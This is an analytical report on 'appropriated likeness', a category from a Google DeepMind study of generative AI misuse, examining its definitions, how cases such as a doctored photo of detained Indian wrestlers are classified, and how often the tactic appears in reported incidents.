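# Appropriated likeness as a generative AI misuse tactic

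## What appropriated likeness means and where the term comes from

Appropriated likeness is the use of generative AI to make or alter a still image of a real person. In May 2023, for example, someone altered a selfie of detained Indian wrestlers on a police bus to show them smiling. The BBC's *Wrestlers' protest* reported that they were not smiling in the original.

The term comes from *Generative AI Misuse*, a June 2024 study by Marchal, Xu and four colleagues at Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Jigsaw (a Google unit that works on misinformation and similar threats) and Google.org (the company's charitable arm). Earlier research had mostly used hypothetical scenarios, and public databases of AI incidents concentrated on the harm done. The researchers wanted to know what people were actually doing with generative AI tools, so they sorted incidents by tactic. The *International AI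 Safety Report 2026* cites the study.

Marchal and colleagues give two definitions of the tactic, one stricter than the other. The shorter and looser one, in their table of tactics, is "use or alter a person's likeness or other identifying features". A likeness is whatever lets others recognise a particular person, such as a face, a body or a voice. Bariach, at the Oxford Internet Institute, describes it as the characteristics that distinguish one person sufficiently from everyone else. Under the fuller definition, in the running text, the output must depict a real person "in a static manner and at a fixed point in time". Their example is a synthetic image of a celebrity in a country the celebrity has never visited.

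The static condition makes the category described in the text much narrower than the one defined in the table. The table's wording alone would cover almost any deepfake of a real person (a realistic AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video of someone), including a cloned voice on a live phone call. *Researchers Develop Taxonomy of Generative AI Misuse From Real World Data* (Iyer, 2024), an outside summary, followed the text and gave "a fake photo of a celebrity" as the typical case.

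### Misuse, and the tactics around this one

The study covers only misuse, meaning the deliberate use of generative AI tools by individuals or organisations to help with or carry out actions that may lead to harm. It adapts this definition from *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (2022), by Blauth, Gstrein and Zwitter. Attacks on the AI systems themselves also count as misuse.

Because misuse must be "deliberate" under that definition, the study excludes malfunctions, such as an image generator giving an invented character a real person's face when nobody meant it to. The word "may" means that a doctored picture can count as misuse without proof that it did any damage.

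The paper uses "generative AI" to mean large models that learn from text, audio, code, images and video, mostly from public sources, and that people can adapt to many tasks. Its examples include GPT-4, Gemini, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion. (It describes such models as training on "billions of parameters" of this material, which must be a slip, since parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, not its training data.) Under this definition, a photograph retouched by hand falls outside the category, even if it is identical to one that a model produced. Marchal and Xu (2024), in *Mapping the misuse of generative AI*, a summary for a general audience, point out that the dataset makes no direct comparison with older methods such as ordinary image editing.

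The study divides misuse into exploiting what a system can do and compromising the system itself. Someone who exploits an image editor uses it more or less as its makers intended, but puts the result to harmful use. Someone can compromise a system by, for instance, jailbreaking it (getting around its safety restrictions) or poisoning the data it learns from. Appropriated likeness is one of ten exploitation tactics in the study. The text gives eight compromise tactics, but the accompanying table and a later count of tactics by goal both give nine.

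Of the ten tactics of exploitation, five produce realistic depictions of people. Another three, intellectual property infringement, counterfeit and falsification, produce realistic depictions of other things. Falsification means fabricating evidence, such as documents, events or places, and presenting it as real. The remaining two are scaling and amplification, which concerns volume, and targeting and personalisation, which concerns audience.

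To tell the depictions of people apart, Marchal and colleagues asked whether the output shows a real person or an invented one, whether the depiction is static or in real-time interaction, and how someone is using it. The answers give these definitions:

- Impersonation is assuming a real person's identity and ostensibly acting on that person's behalf in real time. The study's example is a set of automated phone calls in the voice of President Biden, apparently meant to keep people in New Hampshire from voting.
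- Appropriated likeness also involves a real person, but in a static depiction.
- Sockpuppeting is creating synthetic personas or accounts that belong to no real person, such as the crowd of fake social media accounts that defended the United Arab Emirates' presidency of a climate summit.
- Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexually explicit material made with an adult's likeness.
- Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexually explicit material of children.

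Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) are not quite defined by the same criteria as the other tactics. The paper acknowledges that either can involve impersonation, appropriated likeness or sockpuppeting, but it separates them because the harm is of a different order and because companies' rules generally forbid such material however it is used. A faked nude photograph of an actress is therefore classed as NCII, even though it is a static depiction of a real person.

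In the paper's terms, a tactic is what someone does with the AI tool, and a goal is why they do it. The paper lists sixteen goals, one of which is "unclear". A strategy is a recurring combination of goal, tactic, use and target. For example, when people shared AI-generated pictures of politicians looking aged to suggest that they were unfit to lead, the tactic was appropriated likeness, the goal was opinion manipulation, and the strategy was defamation. The authors recorded one main goal for each case but allowed several tactics. They describe their reading of people's motives as an educated guess from the press coverage.

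### How the authors built the category

The researchers drew their first set of categories from a review of academic and grey literature (reports and papers published outside journals) on malicious uses of generative AI. They then collected media reports from January 2023 to March 2024 to test the categories and add to them.

The reports came from a proprietary social listening tool and a manual search. The tool is software that gathered public posts and articles from millions of sources, including X, Reddit, blogs and established news outlets. The manual search covered reputable news sources and blogs from 1 January 2023 to 5 March 2024. For that search, the researchers paired words for the technology, such as "deepfake" or "Midjourney", with words for abuse, such as "victim" or "fake". They then removed duplicates and anything out of scope, which left 191 cases.

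Two of the authors read each report independently and noted the tactics in it. They revised and expanded the categories as patterns emerged, and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus.

This is a normal way to build a typology from qualitative material, with the usual weakness that the boundaries weren't tested on new cases. The same 191 cases were used to define the categories and then sorted into them. The paper also doesn't report how often the two readers agreed before they talked. That figure would have been especially useful for appropriated likeness, because distinguishing a static depiction from one that acts in real time takes judgement. Outsiders also can't repeat the half of the search that used the listening tool, because the tool is proprietary.

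### Inpainting and outpainting

The image of the smiling wrestlers began as a genuine photograph. Marchal and colleagues write that the tactic often uses inpainting and outpainting, two ways image models can edit existing pictures.

Inpainting removes or replaces an object inside the frame, or fills a hole. Outpainting continues the picture past its original borders. OpenAI's *Introducing Outpainting*, which announced the feature for the image generator DALL·E, stressed that the added area takes account of the shadows, reflections and textures already in the image. Photoshop offers both under the names Generative Fill and Generative Expand, which Adobe's *Generative AI features overview* presents as everyday editing functions. The study refers readers to Generative Fill.

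The study cites *RePaint* (2022), by Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues, for the underlying technique. Their method relies on a diffusion model, a type of image generator. During training, random speckle, called noise, gradually covers each picture, and the model learns to remove it one step at a time. The trained model can then start from pure noise and produce a convincing picture of something that never existed.

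When the method fills a gap in a real photograph, the new content has to fit what is already there. A mask marks the region to replace. At every step, the program adds a suitable amount of visual noise to the real photograph outside the mask and joins it to the model's latest guess for the area inside. This way, the real part keeps influencing the generated part as both become clearer.

At first, the filling tended to have the right texture but the wrong content. In one example, the model filled a gap in a picture of a dog with fur that matched the coat but made no sense where it was. Lugmayr and colleagues fixed this by adding some noise back after a step and running the step again, so that the model could repeatedly adjust the new region to fit the old. The benefit levelled off at about ten repetitions. They tested the method on faces and general photographs, and asked people which of two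 fillings looked more realistic. Because the process starts from random noise, it can fill the same gap in many different ways.

Outpainting is a similar problem, except that the missing area lies outside the picture. The picture borders the new area on only one side, so the model works from that edge and invents the rest.

This is useful for deception because so much of the finished picture can be true. In the wrestlers' case, the bus, the police officers and the wrestlers were all real. A sceptical viewer could have confirmed all of those details and still come away with a false idea of how the wrestlers had behaved.

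Neither technique is part of the definition, however, since the study uses the word "often". A picture that a model generates only from a written description, like the one of the celebrity abroad, fits the category as well as a retouched photograph does.

### Consent, purpose and the wider sense of the term

In ordinary English, to appropriate something is to take it without permission, so it is a little surprising that neither of the study's definitions of appropriated likeness mentions consent. Neither mentions a particular purpose either.

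The authors could easily have written consent in, since the same table defines intellectual property infringement as using someone's property "without their permission". Their examples suggest that they didn't need it. In the appendix, Marchal and colleagues put appropriated likeness (together with falsification) under a strategy they call image cultivation, which means generating media that create a good impression of a public figure. One of the cases they describe under that trend is an Argentine presidential candidate whose own campaign staff used altered images to make him look strong and charismatic, including as a soldier in battle. Presumably he didn't mind. The appendix also files under appropriated likeness the robocalls that reach voters in their own languages, and the paper's text describes politicians simulating their own voices for that purpose. (A robocall is not much of a static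 depiction, so here the authors seem to have worked from the table's looser wording.)

The purposes vary just as widely. Appropriated likeness includes making an opponent look old and making your own candidate look heroic. The only limits come from the definition of misuse, which requires the act to be deliberate and potentially harmful. In the campaign cases, the concern is deception, because the campaigns didn't properly disclose their use of AI.

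When people speak of someone's likeness being appropriated or misappropriated, they nearly always mean without consent, and they usually have some wrong in mind, such as profiting from a person's fame or fooling the public. The study's definition includes neither element. People also rarely use the term only for static pictures. In October 2025, after actors had complained about AI copies of themselves, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to protect performers from "the misappropriation of their voice and likeness", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, on its video generator, counts both appearance and voice as likeness and ties their use to consent. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid using someone's likeness, including their voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity".

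Other classifications also make consent central. IBM's *Nonconsensual use risk for AI* covers imitating people without their consent in any medium, including video, images and audio. Tech Policy Press' *Deepfakes and Beyond* sorts digital duplicates of people by whether the person consented and whether they are alive, regardless of whether the duplicate moves or speaks. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) use the neutral term "likeness generation" for what the models do, but observe that the results often show people without their control or consent. In US law, the right of publicity adds a commercial purpose. According to Splagounias's *Rethinking the Right of Publicity in the Era of Generative AI* (2024), its original aim was to stop others from commercialising a person's likeness without consent.

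The study's category only partly overlaps with this larger one. A cloned voice that talks to a victim on the phone is a misappropriated likeness in the common sense, but it is impersonation under the study's definitions. A flattering fake photograph that a candidate's own staff release, with the candidate's approval and without disclosure, is appropriated likeness in the study, though hardly anyone else would call it that. A figure for one sense therefore can't be used as an estimate for the other, even as a minimum.

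In the rest of this report, "appropriated likeness" means the tactic as the study defines it, which is depicting a real person in a static form, with or without consent. The report uses this definition to classify and count cases. Laws and company rules mostly depend on consent and also cover voice and video, so the report uses a broader definition when discussing them and calls it "the wider sense".

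## How to decide whether a case belongs to the category

Marchal and colleagues give three questions for telling the tactics apart. Their definitions also imply a check before those questions and another after them. In order, the whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Did someone deliberately use generative AI to make or alter the depiction? If not, the case falls outside the study.
2. Does it show a real person? If the person is invented, the tactic may be sockpuppeting.
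3. Is the depiction static, or does it interact with people in real time?
4. How is someone using it? If they use it to act in the person's name, the tactic is impersonation.
5. Is it sexually explicit? If so, it is NCII when the person is an adult and child sexual abuse material when the person is a child, whatever the other answers were.

A static depiction of a real person that passes the fourth and fifth checks is appropriated likeness. The fifth check overrides the rest, so it makes sense to start with it when screening live reports. A case can also involve a second tactic, such as falsification.

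### The wrestlers' photograph

On 28 May 2023, Delhi Police detained several of India's leading wrestlers as they tried to march to the new parliament building. The wrestlers wanted the arrest of the president of the national wrestling federation, a member of parliament for the governing BJP, over allegations that he had sexually harassed at least seven women wrestlers. A selfie from the police vehicle soon spread online, showing Vinesh Phogat, Sangeeta Phogat and others smiling. A BJP official in Bengal posted it with the words "Drama is over", according to the Indian fact-checking site Alt News.

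In *Photo Of Wrestler Vinesh Phogat Smiling In Police Van Is Morphed*, Chowdhury (2023) investigated whether AI had altered the picture for BOOM, another Indian fact-checker. Chowdhury first looked at the replies to a filmmaker's tweet of the picture, where many users said that someone had added the smiles and some posted an otherwise identical version without them. Bajrang Punia, one of the protesting wrestlers, had also put both versions on Facebook and called the smiling one fake. BOOM then ran the unsmiling version through several AI editing apps, and one, FaceApp, produced an exact match for the viral picture.

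An exact match is strong evidence, since two separate edits are unlikely to produce the same teeth and creases, but it doesn't quite prove which picture came first. The timing shows that the unsmiling photograph did. Alt News found that the journalist Mandeep Punia had tweeted it at 12:28 that afternoon, and Borgohain (2023), in *Viral photo of wrestlers Vinesh and Sangeeta Phogat smiling is manipulated*, put that hours before the viral version. Both fact-checks repeated the FaceApp test with the same result, and both noted that the smiling sisters had dimples, which neither has in her own social media pictures.

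The fact-checks name people who shared the picture but not whoever made it. That doesn't matter much for this check, because adding smiles to a row of faces has to be deliberate.

The wrestlers are real people, and the photograph is static. People shared it as proof that the protest was an act, but nobody used it to speak or act in the wrestlers' names, so it isn't impersonation. It also isn't sexually explicit. The case counts as appropriated likeness under either of the study's definitions.

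A second item from the same day should not be counted as AI misuse, because it was genuine footage taken out of context. Some users shared a video of Vinesh Phogat smiling and waving from the police vehicle, and asked sarcastically whether that was edited too. Alt News explained that she was sarcastically calling out congratulations on a new India. The video misled people about her in much the same way as the first item, but it was not edited.

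### Does FaceApp count as generative AI?

FaceApp is a phone app that edits faces, for example by adding a smile or making someone look younger. When the app was new, NVIDIA, whose chips the developers used, reported that a small, self-funded Russian group had built it in eight months. It ran on "deep generative convolutional neural networks", which learn visual patterns from example pictures and use them to produce new pictures. In Wellesley College's *FaceApp Has Users Wondering About More than Their Future Looks*, a computer scientist guessed that the ageing filter used a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images, another learns to tell them from real ones, and training them against each other improves both.

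FaceApp generates images in the everyday sense, but the study's definition of generative AI also requires a large-scale model that people can adapt to a range of tasks. A small team's app that performs a fixed set of face edits doesn't obviously meet either condition, although its makers may have changed the technology by 2023. A strict reading of the definition could therefore exclude the case that Marchal and colleagues chose to illustrate the tactic.

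They presumably didn't intend that, since their description reads more like an introduction to the technology than a size limit. Few people judging a case could find out how large an app's model was. A more practical test, which FaceApp meets, is whether a trained model produced the new part of the picture.

### Other pictures in the study's appendix

The appendix assigns seven uses to appropriated likeness, and the table gives a reported case of each. Marchal and colleagues mention the first four cases, and the other three fit their descriptions of the uses.

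| Use in the appendix | Reported case | What the AI supplied | Still image of a real person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering protesters or dissidents | Indian wrestlers | Smiles | Yes |
| Making politicians look older | Imran Khan | Wrinkles and grey hair | No, a video |
| Showing politicians in compromising situations | Donald Trump and Anthony Fauci | Three entire pictures | Yes, inside a video |
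| Creating a good impression of a public figure | Sergio Massa | Posters and videos | The posters only |
| Robocalls in voters' languages | Eric Adams | A voice | No |
| Content creators reading out their own addresses | Video game voice actors | Voices | No |
| Songs or books passed off as a known artist's | Frank Ocean, Jane Friedman | A singing voice, probably text | No |

The text of the study refers to "images" of politicians who look aged, but the case it cites is a video. On 2 June 2023, social media users posted a nine-second clip of Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, saying that he had been left alone. He looked greyer and more lined than usual, which users attributed to stress in their captions. Soch Fact Check traced the clip to an address that Khan had streamed live the day before, in which the sentences, clothes and flags were the same. The comparison shows someone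 altered the footage. Soch Fact Check attributed the change to an AI filter but, unlike BOOM, didn't recreate the effect.

A clip of a man talking isn't static, so the fuller definition ought to exclude it. The coding makes more sense if cases are judged by what the AI changed. Khan did say those words, and the filter altered only how he looked. This seems a reasonable way to treat edited video, but it is an interpretation, and a coder who adopts it should write it down.

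The pictures of Trump and Fauci raise the reverse problem because they are stills within a video. On 5 June 2023, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign posted a 44-second video attacking Trump for not dismissing Fauci, a leading figure in the US response to Covid-19. It included a collage of six pictures of the two men. The AI Incident Database's *Ron DeSantis ad uses AI-generated photos of Trump, Fauci* (2023), a copy of a fact-check by the news agency AFP, identified three as real photographs from March 2020. In the other three, Trump embraced Fauci and appeared to kiss him on the cheek.

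AFP had no original to compare these pictures with, because the model had apparently made the whole scene. Reverse image searches found no source. AFP relied on three forensic experts, who pointed to blurred hair, a misplaced thumb and gibberish on a White House sign. One expert called the pictures "almost certainly AI generated" and another was "pretty sure" they weren't real. This evidence is weaker than BOOM's exact match, but still good enough to classify the case. Such evidence will be harder to find as image models stop making these visual mistakes.

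The DeSantis campaign's collage of Trump and Fauci belongs to the category because each fake picture is a static depiction of real people, wherever it appears. Their embrace isn't sexually explicit, so the case isn't non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). In Michigan Public's *DeSantis campaign shares apparent AI-generated fake images of Trump and Fauci* (2023), a person familiar with the DeSantis operation insisted that the video was "not an ad" but a social media post. That distinction could matter under advertising rules, but it doesn't affect whether the case belongs to the category.

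It is hard to say whether the flattering AI-generated pictures of Sergio Massa in Argentina's 2023 election were misuse. His campaign trained its own version of the image generator Stable Diffusion on photographs of the country's main politicians, according to a New York Times report carried by the Deccan Herald. Staff then asked it for images including a Soviet-style propaganda poster of Massa as a leader of "authority and determination". The campaign wanted to make Massa, a rather staid economy minister, look bold, and to appeal to young voters through memes and pop culture.

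The study's objection to these pictures is that the campaign didn't disclose its use of AI. But the newspaper found that the campaigns' AI content up to then was either labelled or so obviously fabricated that it was unlikely to fool even the most credulous voter. Context's *How AI shaped Milei's path to Argentina presidency* likewise describes most of the election's AI images as satirical. The posters are static depictions of a real person, and Massa's consent doesn't exclude them from the category. But without deception, it is hard to see what harm makes them misuse, so they are a poor model for other cases. A much better model would be a realistic, unlabelled photograph of a candidate at a charity event that never took place.

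Context also reports a doctored video that appeared to show Massa using drugs, with his image and voice added to existing footage. The video matches the appendix's "compromising situation", which doesn't specify a medium. But someone applying the fuller definition should leave it out, because it isn't static and the AI changed far more than the subject's wrinkles.

### Voices, songs and books

Recordings are the hardest cases to classify, because the study's distinction between static and real-time depictions doesn't match its own classifications. An advertisement in which a fake celebrity recommends an investment is fixed before anyone sees it, and viewers can't interact with it, but the appendix lists celebrity scam ads as impersonation. The text's own example of impersonation is also a recording, an audio clip in which someone claims to be a famous politician.

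"Real time" therefore can't mean live. Marchal and colleagues also call impersonations "active depictions", which is probably closer to what they meant. Most of their coding fits a simple test for impersonation: whether the AI makes a person appear to address an audience with words that aren't their own. A scam ad meets this test, as does a video that Massa's campaign made of his opponent, Javier Milei, explaining a market in human organs. The fake embrace and the aged Khan don't meet it.

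Robocalls in voters' languages are an awkward case for this test. In October 2023, Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, told reporters that the city had been making robocalls in an AI version of his own voice. *Eric Adams’ revelation that he uses AI to speak in Mandarin* (Izaguirre, 2023) reports that the calls promoted hiring events in languages including Mandarin and Yiddish. They didn't disclose that AI had made them or that Adams speaks only English. "The mayor is making deep fakes of himself," said Albert Fox Cahn, who ran an anti-surveillance group.

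These calls closely resemble the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire in form, and the study classes those as impersonation. The main difference is that Adams approved these calls. Because a person can't impersonate himself, the study presumably had to class them as appropriated likeness, which its table defines more loosely. That definition doesn't mention consent, but consent seems to determine which of the two tactics applies here.

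In Vice's *Video Game Voice Actors Doxed and Harassed in Targeted AI Voice Attack*, victims described how trolls had cloned their voices, made the clones read out their home addresses and posted the clips on Twitter. One clip opened with the actor's first name and "this is", as if she were introducing herself, and went on to slurs and talk of killing people. The actors hadn't consented to any of this. One of them told Gizmodo that the attacks followed the actors' public criticism of generative AI. The harassers credited the clips to the voice company ElevenLabs, which denied that its software had made them.

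Marchal and colleagues code clips of people reading out their own addresses as appropriated likeness, but in the row just above, they code clips of people making abusive or racist statements as impersonation. The voice actors' clips combined both kinds of content. The two rows may reflect different coding decisions about similar recordings, and impersonation is the better label for both.

Forged songs and books contain less of a person's likeness. The appendix codes them as both counterfeit and "Appropriateness Likeness", clearly a misprint. In Vice's *Scammer Made Thousands Selling ‘Leaked’ Frank Ocean Tracks That Were Fake, AI-Generated*, a seller admitted hiring a musician to make about nine songs with a model of Ocean's voice. Collectors paid around 13,000 Canadian dollars for what they thought were leaked recordings. Kahn (2023) also reported the fake leaks. These songs at least had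 a voice that listeners recognised as Ocean's, but a song is hardly a depiction of him at one point in time, and counterfeit describes the fraud better.

In Bloomberg Law's *Fake Books on Amazon Drive Authors to Shield Their Names From AI* (2023), the writer Jane Friedman described finding several titles on her Amazon profile that she hadn't written. She thought they were "most likely AI-generated", an informed suspicion but not proof. According to Quartz, the books imitated her style without copying her text, which is presumably why such a case counts as counterfeit and not as intellectual property infringement, the label the study gives to a ChatGPT replica of another author's book. The table's definition of appropriated likeness can stretch to cover Friedman because a name is an identifying feature, but the fuller definition can't because the books don't depict her, whether by face or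 by voice.

Anyone applying the fuller definition should therefore exclude all voice and text cases, even though the study's own figures include some. This changes the totals, but someone classifying a single case only needs to record which definition they used.

### People who have died

The study describes two cases in which AI was used to make dead people appear to speak. In February 2024, two activist groups made recordings in the voices of school shooting victims to press the US Congress to act on gun violence. In August 2023, TikTok creators made dead or missing children appear to narrate what had happened to them. In the appendix, pleas by dead victims are coded as impersonation, while videos in which dead people describe their deaths are coded as sockpuppeting.

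The second label contradicts the study's own definition, since sockpuppeting requires a wholly synthetic persona and these children existed. Perhaps the coder reasoned that a dead person can't take part in anything, so the speaker must be an invention. But that would apply equally to the shooting victims. (The two cases don't stay together under goals either. The text discusses both under reach, meaning the effort to get a message to more people, while the appendix moves the gun campaign to opinion manipulation.)

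The three questions don't require the person to be alive, so the consistent answer is to treat the dead as real people. Both sets of recordings are then impersonation. A generated photograph of a dead child at a birthday party that never took place would be appropriated likeness if the use could do harm.

### Sorting by harm instead

Several of these disputes arise because the study sorts cases by what someone did with the tool. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) instead sorts them by who gets hurt and how, so it matters little whether a deceptive picture began as a real photograph or whether its subject seems to be acting. The paper identifies seven groups of harm, although its conclusion lists only six and leaves out security.

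They also separate generating a likeness from distributing it, and treat harm as dependent on context. The wrestlers' case shows why this is useful. Adding a smile with FaceApp is harmless in most holiday photographs, and might have been harmless here if the picture had stayed on one phone. The damage came from posting it on the day of the arrests as proof that the protest was staged. Someone deciding what a platform should remove needs to know when a picture was posted and what it was presented as showing, which can't be inferred from the name of the tactic.

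However, a developer who wants to know which functions people abuse, or what to test before releasing an image editor, will learn more from the study's tactics than from a scheme based on harm. Bariach and colleagues also define likeness visually and deal only with images, so their scheme doesn't cover the voice actors or Adams's calls. The study classifies both, though unevenly.

The two approaches can be combined. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) labels each incident twice, once for what went wrong and once for the harm. Incidents labeled as both malicious use and harm to people's autonomy were mostly impersonation. A record of appropriated likeness could likewise have one column for the tactic and another for the harm. Two coders might still disagree about the tactic in the voice actors' case, but they would easily agree that someone had published the victims'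 home addresses.

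## How common the tactic is and how to count it

Marchal and colleagues found appropriated likeness in 20 of their 191 cases, or about one in ten. Impersonation was nearly three times as common, with 55 cases.

The paper sorts the 20 cases by modality (the medium of the output) and by goal. Twelve were images, four were text, two were audio and two were video. By goal, twelve were attempts at opinion manipulation, three were scams or fraud, and monetisation, harassment and research had one each. The goal of the other two was unclear. The paper doesn't list goals by modality, so the twelve images aren't necessarily the twelve attempts at opinion manipulation.

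Of the 55 impersonation cases, 22 were scams or fraud and 20 were opinion manipulation. This makes sense, since a scammer can use a cloned voice to ask a victim for money, while a still picture mostly changes what people think of the person in it. Counts of appropriated likeness are therefore of little use for tracking fraud, but they matter more for political deception, where the tactic came up as often as sockpuppeting and almost as often as falsification (14 cases).

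### Which percentage to quote

The paper offers three possible denominators. The percentages below are calculations from its tables, with the underlying counts in brackets.

| Denominator | Appropriated likeness | NCII | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 191 cases | 10.5% (20) | 11.5% (22) | 28.8% (55) |
| 249 tactic counts, by goal | 8.0% (20) | 8.8% (22) | 22.1% (55) |
| 258 links between tactics and modalities | 7.8% (20) | 9.3% (24) | 21.7% (56) |

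There are more tactic counts than cases because one case can involve several tactics. The 249 counts also include 30 attacks on AI systems, such as jailbreaking. The table of modalities excludes those, leaving 219, but it counts a tactic once for each medium involved, so its total is 258. Sockpuppeting rises from 31 to 48 this way, presumably because a fake profile needs both a picture and text. Appropriated likeness stays at 20, so each of those cases seems to have been recorded under a single medium.

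Appropriated likeness was involved in 10.5% of the 191 cases and made up 8.0% of the 249 tactic counts. The 8.0% figure is comparable with the paper's own percentages, which are evidently shares of tactic counts, although the text calls them shares of "reported cases". Theiven percentages are 13% for scaling and amplification and 12% for falsification. Their counts, 34 and 29, are roughly those percentages of 249, but 17.8% and 15.2% of 191.

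The text also ranks appropriated likeness above NCII among the tactics that manipulate human likeness, although both tables show more cases of NCII. The gap is only two cases, but the tables are the better source for the order.

### How far coding decisions could move the result

With only 20 cases, a few classification decisions make a large difference. The fuller definition excludes the four text cases and two audio cases, leaving 14, or 7.3% of all cases. If the two videos are also excluded, 12 remain, or 6.3%.

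The figure could also go up. If a second team judged 10 of the 55 impersonation cases to be static, appropriated likeness would rise from 20 cases to 30, or 15.7% of cases, and impersonation would fall to 45. The 10 is an arbitrary number chosen for illustration. The study links impersonation to still images only four times, so the team would have to count some recordings as static to reach 10. A team that counted every finished recording as static would move far more than 10, because audio and video account for 49 of impersonation's 56 links.

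In its wider sense, which includes impersonation and NCII, appropriated likeness accounts for a much larger total, 97 of the 249 tactic counts (39%). This figure is approximate because some cases may appear under two of the three tactics and a few of the people depicted had consented.

Outsiders can't settle these questions by recounting the cases, because the paper gives totals and examples but no full list. The examples also don't quite match the totals. The appendix describes three uses of appropriated likeness that involve a voice (robocalls, voice actors reading out their addresses, and forged songs), but the table of modalities has only two audio entries for the tactic. The same table links counterfeit only to text, even though the appendix codes forged songs as counterfeit.

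### What press reports miss

All these percentages describe press coverage, which may differ a good deal from what people do with the tools. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that news outlets favour sensational incidents, and that covert or hard-to-detect misuse may never be reported. Fact-checkers look into a fake picture of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci almost at once, but they probably never hear about a doctored photograph of an office worker that colleagues pass around. A good enough edit may also go unreported because it fools everyone who sees it.

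The true number of cases must therefore be higher than the number reported in the press. It is harder to say whether the tactic's share of reported cases is too low, because cases involving other tactics also go unreported. Fraud victims, for instance, often have reasons to keep quiet.

The search terms may also have missed some cases. The keywords for the manual search included the image generators Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, but not FaceApp, Photoshop or "morphed", the word in BOOM's headline about the wrestlers. The listening tool may have caught some of these cases, but a search built around the names of AI models will tend to miss pictures that people altered with an ordinary editing app.

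The figures for goals are less certain than those for modality because each relies on the researchers' guess at one main motive. Someone who posts a fake photograph of a politician may want to persuade people, amuse them and gain followers at the same time. Parody is a separate goal in the study, with four impersonation cases and no cases of appropriated likeness, but a different coder might have put a few of the twelve political ones there.

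Marchal and Xu add that anecdotal evidence suggests older methods of manipulation were still more common than generative AI in 2024. The study's count therefore covers only the AI-made pictures of real people that the press reported and the researchers found, not all the doctored ones in circulation.

The data end in March 2024. In most of the cases, people prompted models with text, and the researchers expected new patterns of misuse once people could prompt with images and video. Appropriated likeness often starts from an existing photograph, so it may well have become more common since then, but the study can't confirm that.

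### Later counts

No later count appears to use the study's categories of tactics, so no comparable trend can be drawn. More broadly, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the criminal use of AI-generated content as well documented but finds that systematic data on its prevalence and severity remain limited.

The most-used source is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of media reports. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents of all kinds in the database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Records of malicious actors using AI for disinformation and scams rose from 20 in 2022 to 211 in 2025, according to Rolling Stone figures in MIT FutureTech's *The MIT AI Risk Initiative featured in Rolling Stone* (2026). In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*,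 which classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database, systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

This is good evidence that reports of AI misuse have multiplied. It doesn't isolate still pictures of real people, and an increase in reports is partly an increase in reporting. (A tally by Cybernews, which Voice&Data reported, found synthetic voice, video or image impersonation in 179 of the database's 346 incidents for 2025. It is a lead worth checking, but it too mixes all the media together.)

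Atherton's (2026) quarterly summary of the database, *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 108 records added between November 2025 and January 2026. At least six of their titles concern a still picture of a named person that someone reportedly made or altered with AI, and don't mention sexual content. In one case, nearly the reverse of the wrestlers' case, the White House reportedly shared an arrest photograph of a Minnesota protester, Nekima Levy Armstrong, in January 2026 that AI had apparently altered to show her crying. Six in 108 can't be compared with the study's one in ten because the batch also includes robotaxi accidents, chatbot errors and faulty facial recognition.

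Among the 109 records added from February to April, Atherton counted 22 scams with synthetic media, 16 cases of political or geopolitical misinformation, 12 of misuse involving privacy, identity, voice or likeness, and 11 of sexual abuse or harassment. For the 148 records added from May to July, the counts were 27, 25, 12 and 12. The third group mentions likeness but is not a count of appropriated likeness. In the later batch, it includes a generated image that misled the authorities searching for an escaped wolf, and a picture of a homeless man who didn't exist, while a fake image of Thailand's prime minister dining with a businessman is in the earlier batch's political group.

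Atherton warns against using the groups to measure how often harms occur. Kosovo, for example, accounts for 14 of the 25 political records added from May to July because Atherton noticed reports about the country's election and then worked backwards through the local press. Judging by their titles, 11 of the 14 records concern videos and three concern still images. This may mean that political fakes have moved towards video since the study, but one country's records are weak evidence for it.

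The AI Incident Database's own tags are no better for counting cases. Its page for *Impersonated public figures* lists only a handful of incidents, including a pornography prosecution, an investment scam network and a political party's video.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* uses the method closest to the study's. It combines the AI Incident Database with a similar collection, AIAAIC, excludes incidents that didn't involve generative AI, and codes the remaining 499 by hand. It records each incident's modality, but not whether a depiction was static or acted in the person's name. The paper cautions that its data are probably not representative of how often harms occur.

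### Voice cloning and political deepfakes

Two studies of related subjects drew on more than press reports. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) examines the misuse of synthetic voices. It uses 569 incidents from two AI incident databases and two US government sources on fraud and internet crime, 2,221 Reddit posts and comments, and 1,067 reports from 187 people in the United States, 96 of them voice actors.

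These totals are much larger than the study's, but they measure something else. The participants reported suspected incidents as well as ones they had experienced, and some described misuse that they only feared. Sharma and colleagues state that their work doesn't quantify prevalence. Since it covers only voices, hardly any of the misuse it describes would count as appropriated likeness under the fuller definition. Their work is more useful for the wider sense of the term, because it shows that the problem extends well beyond celebrities. The general public was the largest group of victims in the 569 incidents, with 235. They also report an agreement score of 0.81 between their two coders on the initial samples (1 would be perfect agreement), a kind of figure that Marchal and colleagues don't give.

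For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the countries' 2024 elections. The interviewees were fact-checkers, journalists and officials, and in India also influencers and political consultants who made AI-generated content. Many saw relatively few deceptive fakes, although they had expected a flood. The Indian technology reporter Nilesh Christopher said AI was instead "being co-opted" for voter outreach and political memes.

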